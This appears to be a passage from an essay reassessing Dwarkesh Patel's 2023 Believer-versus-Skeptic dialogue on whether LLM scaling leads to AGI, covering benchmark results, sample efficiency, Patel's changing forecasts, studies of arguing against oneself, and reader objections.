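Other measures of capability don't show the bend that OpenAI's loss shows in early 2026. According to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR hypothesize that this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, which affects test scores but not loss.

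Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures had already sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The exception, WeirdML V2, gives models only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that RL training had not focused on. This somewhat supports the Skeptic, because it suggests that gains from RL carry over less well to unfamiliar conditions.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. Such a plot would show how much of the fall came from scaling in the narrow sense and how much from better methods. Another year of data should show whether gw is right about the backlog.

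### Benchmarks

Models now do very well on the kinds of test that the Skeptic said would be impressive. In 2023, Claude 2 solved fewer than 5% of the programming problems in SWE-bench. By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers had checked. The conditions were easier in one respect, because newer models can run code and try again.

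However, METR reported in March 2026, in one of its research *Notes*, that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that pass the tests. This is close to what the Skeptic suspected about benchmarks in general, though half of a high score is still far more than any model could achieve in 2023.

The ARC puzzles were meant to be hard to solve from memory. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 87.5% on the original puzzles with a very large compute allowance. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Three months later the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop told The Decoder that models had a long way to go on it and still needed new ideas. ARC-AGI-3 then replaced static puzzles with unfamiliar interactive environments that a model must explore. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement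 reported a score of 99.9% on it. The model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

The Skeptic can no longer say that models fail on new puzzles. It is still not known how well they do on work that lasts weeks and has no clear test of success. The best evidence would come from giving models whole projects and having the people who need the results judge the work.

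The reversal curse is harder to assess. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) reports that also training models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact, greatly reduced it. This works around the problem but doesn't make ordinary training any better at teaching models a fact in both directions. It is unclear whether the newest models still show the effect. Repeating the original experiment with invented facts would settle this, since high scores on questions about celebrities may only mean that the training text stated the facts in both directions.

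### Sample efficiency

On the last point, Patel argued the Skeptic's side for more than a year. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he wrote that models can't learn on the job. A human employee may be of little use at first but becomes valuable by picking up context and learning from mistakes, whereas a model starts each session afresh. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then giving the next student written notes on what the last one did wrong. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), he asked why labs were paying to train models in skills such as using Excel and web browsers, since there would be little point if models would soon learn on the job as people do.

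He made the argument most fully in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, although his figures mostly give a ratio between 50,000 and 500,000. He thinks RL doesn't close the gap because it is a way of making more data. It uses compute to find correct answers, often through hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task, and then trains the model to predict them.

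Patel answered both of the Believer's replies, including the claim that evolution had already trained the human brain. He argued that the genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Evolution may have found good settings and goals for learning, but it can't have stored the equivalent of a trained network.

The other reply was that larger models learn more from each token. Patel tested this with the Chinchilla formula, in which separate terms for parameters and data add to the loss. For a model with the best balance of the two, one can work out how much less data would do if the number of parameters were infinite and their term disappeared. The data requirement falls by a factor of

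(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. No increase in size could therefore make up a gap of many thousands. The result assumes that the formula holds far outside the tested range, but it is still a serious problem for the Believer's hope that scale alone would fix sample efficiency.

The size of the gap is less certain, because it shrinks to roughly a thousandfold if one counts everything a person sees and hears. Patel replies that deaf and blind people receive much less of this data and are just as intelligent. He also accepts that inefficient learning may not matter much commercially, because a lab can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of uses.

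The June essay left open whether models that learn so inefficiently could still automate AI research. In November Patel answered that they could, and soon. His main reason was that models had solved famous math problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, without inventing new theories. He argues that AI research rewards the same abilities, because labs care whether a method works, not whether it is deep. He also cites signs that AI is already speeding up the work, including Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. None of this requires a model to learn as efficiently as a person. If he is right, the Skeptic's objection could be true without delaying progress much, because automated researchers could work on that inefficiency themselves.

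His strongest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that its use of AI was probably the main cause. But Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

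The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each lab sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the result of adopting large-scale RL later. A second doubling at either lab, without a new training method to explain it, would be much better evidence for Patel's view.

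### Patel's forecasts in order

Patel's forecasts have different targets, so their dates aren't directly comparable. In 2023 he forecast AGI, meaning AI that can do most cognitive labor. In November 2026 he forecast superintelligence, which he describes as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

| Date of forecast | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | AGI | 70% chance by 2040 |
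| June 2025 | AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish | Even odds by 2028 |
| June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| December 2025 | Human-level learning on the job | Another 5 to 10 years |
| Early 2026, as he recalled it in November | Superintelligence | At least "the better part of a decade" away |
| November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | A couple of years away, possibly a couple of months |
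| November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030, plausibly as early as 2027 |

The clearest change is between Patel's two forecasts of superintelligence, made less than a year apart. A superintelligence would also meet his 2023 definition of AGI, so his latest forecast implies AGI by 2030 as well. He gave no probability for it, so it is hard to say how much more confident he is now than in 2023.

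## How well the dialogue represents both sides, and what readers said

Patel reached his 2023 forecast by writing both sides of a debate. The format made him state a case he doubted. It also required each turn to answer the last, so a missing or weak reply is easier to notice than in an ordinary essay. Psychologists have tested whether such exercises improve judgment, with mixed results.

### Experiments on arguing against oneself

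Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* that people judge evidence badly partly because they don't ask whether the opposite of what they believe might be true. In two experiments with 150 people, participants either weighed new evidence on a social issue or tested an impression of someone's personality. The researchers told some to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Both approaches reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This suggests that a specific task, such as writing the Skeptic's next line, may reduce bias more than resolving to be balanced.

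Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested whether disagreeing with oneself also makes numerical estimates more accurate. They asked 101 students in Basel to guess the dates of 40 historical events. Fifty then had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again. The other 51 guessed a second time without these instructions. Herzog and Hertwig then averaged each student's two guesses for each event.

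They call this method dialectical bootstrapping, and it helps most when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose an event happened in 1700 and a student guesses 1710 and then 1680. The second guess is worse than the first, but the average, 1695, is only five years off.

Averaging two guesses reduced the error by 4.1% for students who had argued against their first guess, and by 0.3% for those who had just guessed again. Averaging with another student's guess reduced it by 7.1%, so arguing against one's own guess gave a little over half the benefit of a second person's guess. Twelve of the 50 students became less accurate using the method.

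White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalyzed the data and found no benefit from the special instructions. Students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, which left the error unchanged, compared with less than 1% for those who had to argue against it. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the improvement on each question and taken each student's median, which was zero for 29 of the 51 students in the comparison group. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By this measure, the error fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131.

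Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the result depends on the measure. They replied that people are reluctant to change their answers, and that a good measure shouldn't ignore this. That is a fair point, but getting people to change their answers is only useful if it makes the averages more accurate.

Van de Calseyde and Efendić, in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, tested something closer to what Patel did by asking people to make their second estimate from the point of view of someone they often disagree with. In five experiments with 6,425 adults, combining the two estimates worked better than guessing twice. A later reanalysis with different statistical models found no gain. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy)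 Questions* offers an explanation, based on three more experiments with 2,884 people. Taking a disagreeing perspective helped on difficult questions, which surely include the arrival of AGI, but did harm on easier ones.

The benefit also depends on combining the two views. *From inner diversity to outer crowds*, a reanalysis of earlier data, reports that when a whole crowd argued against its own first guesses, its second guesses were less accurate on average.

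These results apply only loosely to Patel's forecast, because he gave a probability. The errors in two guesses at a date can cancel if one is too early and the other too late, but two probabilities for the same event always err in the same direction, since it will either happen or not. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, considering the opposite may reduce bias simply because people split the difference between two possibilities, which would make a forecast more moderate whether or not the arguments justified it. Patel could have checked how the dialogue affected him by writing down his odds before he started, but he published only the odds he ended with.

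### Which points go unanswered

The Believer has six turns across the three debates and the Skeptic has five, and the Believer speaks last in the second and third. This slightly favors the Believer, but the most important unanswered argument is the Skeptic's.

In the last turn on data, the Skeptic says that nobody has shown that RL can increase a model's underlying abilities. The Believer has already explained how it might, by rewarding rare successes, but gives no example of this happening. In the next debate, the Believer lists self-play among several improvements that should each be worth many orders of magnitude of scaling, and says that such improvements have consistently delivered this in the past. This assumes the point that the Skeptic has just disputed. Patel may not have had a better answer, given how little the labs were publishing.

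The Believer also says nothing about long tasks. When the Skeptic asks whether a model could do a job for a month and cites the low scores on SWE-bench, the Believer talks instead about Gemini and the older criticisms that GPT-4 had overcome. The Believer doesn't defend MMLU against the charge that it tests memory, either.

The Skeptic also leaves gaps, with no reply to the claim that training on computer code improves reasoning in ordinary language, or to the Othello experiment. The Believer asks why deep learning should hit a ceiling just above mediocre reasoning. The Skeptic answers only indirectly, in a footnote and the appendix, by doubting that gradient descent can produce real insight.

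In the third debate, the Skeptic attacks the theory that predicting text requires understanding. The Believer changes the subject, replying that scaling doesn't need a theory and that the Skeptic should just look at the trend line. A real opponent would probably have objected, but Patel ends the debate there.

### Comparison with real skeptics and believers

A stricter standard is the economist Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test, which a person passes by stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues that this should be a normal part of disagreement, while steelmanning is useful only occasionally. He says that what someone believes is a question of fact, and that replacing the belief with a better one makes it harder to understand the person or notice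 their mistakes. He quotes Holden Karnofsky's complaint that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views", and Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that the "stronger" version often turns out weaker than the original.

The best reply is *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). Its author usually wants to learn about the world rather than about other people's beliefs. If a criticism is flawed but a repaired version would expose a real problem, repairing it is the way to learn something. Programmers do this all the time when they accept a colleague's suggestion with their own changes. The author agrees that some people make an argument worse while believing they have improved it, and recommends the ideological Turing test for those cases. As a compromise, a commenter suggested steelmanning positions rather than people.

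That compromise suits Patel's essay fairly well. The Skeptic isn't a particular person, and Patel wanted to know whether scaling would work, so he was free to build the best case he could. But many readers will also take the Skeptic as a guide to what skeptics think, and the ideological Turing test is the right test of that. A proper version would mix the Skeptic's lines with text by real skeptics and ask other skeptics to pick out the imitation. Nobody seems to have tried this. A rougher check is to compare the characters with people who hold similar views.

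François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued in a June 2024 podcast interview with Patel that language models mostly store and reapply patterns from their training, while intelligence is the ability to deal with something new. He thinks more data makes a model more skilled but not more intelligent, so scaling would fall short even with unlimited text. The Skeptic shares the concern about generalization but puts it second to the objection that the text will run out. Chollet also proposed an alternative, combining deep learning with a search through possible programs, whereas the Skeptic offers none.

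The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are closer to the Skeptic. In *AI scaling myths*, also from June 2024, they argued that scaling laws predict loss, not the abilities people care about, that developers were running short of good text, and that synthetic data was unlikely to make up for it. The Skeptic had said all of this six months earlier, which suggests that Patel understood the position well. They also argued that companies were under pressure to make models smaller because customers wanted them cheap to run, whereas the Skeptic never asks whether companies will want to keep scaling.

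Like the Believer, Gwern Branwen argues in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that predicting text well enough requires understanding. Branwen adds that a model first lowers its loss by learning easy things such as spelling and grammar. After that, it can improve only by learning harder things such as logic and cause and effect, so a small reduction in loss late in training can bring a large gain in ability. The Believer never makes this point, though it would have been a good answer to the Skeptic's question about whether loss measures anything useful, and OpenAI's figures from 2026 fit it well. Patel leaned towards the Believer, but here he gave that side less than its best case.

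### The 70 to 30 verdict

Patel gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 30% chance that the Skeptic is right and that LLMs, and anything roughly like them, won't get there. These add up to 100% but don't cover every possibility. If LLMs led to AGI in 2045, the Skeptic would be wrong, but AGI would have arrived after 2040. If Patel thought there was a 10% chance of that, he would have to take the 10 points from one of the other two numbers. The simplest fix is to read the 30% as everything except AGI from scaling by 2040, in which case he gave the Skeptic a somewhat lower chance than he wrote.

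AGI could also come from a different kind of AI. That outcome may be part of the 30%, since the Skeptic could still be right about LLMs, but Patel doesn't say how much. His probability of AGI by 2040 from any source could therefore be higher than 70%, though probably only slightly, because he thought the path to AGI would be much longer if scaling failed.

One reader pointed out that "automate most cognitive labor" is vague as well. It could mean that AI replaces lawyers and doctors, or that they keep their jobs and use AI as a decent assistant. People could look at the same facts in 2040 and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

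Another reader made the more basic objection that, after detailed arguments on both sides, the conclusion "basically throws all this reasoning out of the window" and looks at who had been right so far. The reader thought track records were reasonable evidence, but that relying on them made the debate seem a bit pointless. The objection isn't entirely fair, since Patel's reasons for doubt come largely from the debate. He says that LLMs are in serious trouble if synthetic data doesn't work, that the theory behind scaling is murky, and that it is debatable how general the benchmarks are.

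The best defense of the conclusion is that track records matter most when the arguments are inconclusive. Someone who found the two sides evenly matched would start at 50 to 50, and the debate helps to justify that starting point. To reach 70 to 30 for the Believer, they would need only the modest claim that the progress up to 2023 was about 2.3 times as likely if the Believer was right as if the Skeptic was.

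Patel's evidence for the believers' track record is thin. He names three people who had more or less described the progress in advance: Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Gwern Branwen. He doesn't count the believers whose predictions failed, or the skeptics whose predictions came true. One reader asked for a systematic evaluation of specific predictions, which would have been much stronger evidence.

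In his conclusion, Patel also argues that many things possible in theory, such as fusion power and flying cars, have turned out to be too difficult in practice. This is a sensible reason for caution, but neither character raises it, so the Believer never answers it.

### What readers said

Many of Patel's readers liked the format. One told him to write more in this style, and another asked him to put the essay on the podcast feed, which he then did. The critical comments were more informative, because several skeptical readers made arguments that the dialogue's Skeptic had not.

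The most useful exchange was about test questions leaking into training data. A reader with a long career in machine learning went further than the Skeptic's complaint about MMLU and said nobody could judge how well a model generalizes without knowing what it was trained on. The reader easily found many online drawings of animals made with LaTeX, a typesetting system, though researchers had presumed that GPT-4 had never seen any. The reader also cited *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*, a parody in which a tiny model beats the big ones on benchmarks because it was trained on the answers.

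One reader, who worked in email security, asked another what would count as convincing evidence, and suggested ARC. The second reader replied that ARC was already on the internet. Even if a test never leaks, developers tend to choose and publish the models that do well on it. The second reader wanted companies to publish their training data so that researchers could study what a model had memorized. The first reader said that GPT-4 was good at spotting new kinds of malicious email, better than some trained analysts, though not the senior ones. That is reasonable evidence of generalization, since the emails were new, but it is one person's account of one task. The second reader answered that a model can be useful without being intelligent.

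Several readers doubted that synthetic data could work. One argued that a model can't learn anything new about the world from text that it wrote itself. Another felt that feeding a model its own output ought to "break" it, because no extra information comes in. The replies made two good points:

- The aim is to make models more reliable at reasoning, not more knowledgeable. Practice at thinking step by step could remove many errors without adding any facts.
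- Something from outside does have to come in, but it can be as little as a preference, a hint or a reward. This is much easier to get than another internet's worth of text.

The second point directly addresses the worry about information, because a checker's verdicts add information the model didn't have. This doesn't help where there is no good checker, and one reader proposed paying teams of people to write and filter text instead.

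Another reader criticized the Believer's comparison with the steam engine. This reader thinks AI is a new science, not just a new technology, and that a science can't develop without either theory or a large body of systematic experiments. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the scaling laws are based on systematic experiments.

Another skeptic compared a language model outsmarting humanity to a neuron outsmarting a brain. The reader argued that human civilization is the smartest thing on the planet, and that one model could outdo it only by imitating all of it, perhaps as a "virtual civilization". Someone asked why a network of models couldn't do it instead, which is a good question given that OpenAI used thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

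The essay seems to have drawn few longer responses. Someone reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum and noted that it had 40 comments on Patel's site by 4 February 2024. In an archived copy of the repost, the only comment is a summary the forum's staff generated automatically.

### Debates between real people

Six weeks before Patel's essay, the forum LessWrong published *AI Timelines*, a written discussion between the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. They began by estimating when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Patel's characters never give a date or a probability for AGI, so nobody can score their forecasts against each other.

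Real opponents can also raise disagreements that a single author misses. One participant in *AI Timelines* commented on Patel's essay and linked to a part of that discussion about Hofstadter's law, the saying that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for it. The commenter thought the law didn't apply to AGI, and called this "a huge crux between me and other people". Patel raises a similar issue, using fusion power and flying cars, only in his conclusion. In a debate with a real forecaster, it might have been one of the main topics.

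An invented debate has the advantage of being short and orderly, and neither side has a reputation to protect. But nobody can object that the author has misunderstood them. By November 2026 Patel was arguing with real people. He had Kokotajlo and Erdil on his podcast that month, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* he replied to named critics, who could correct him if he had misunderstood them.
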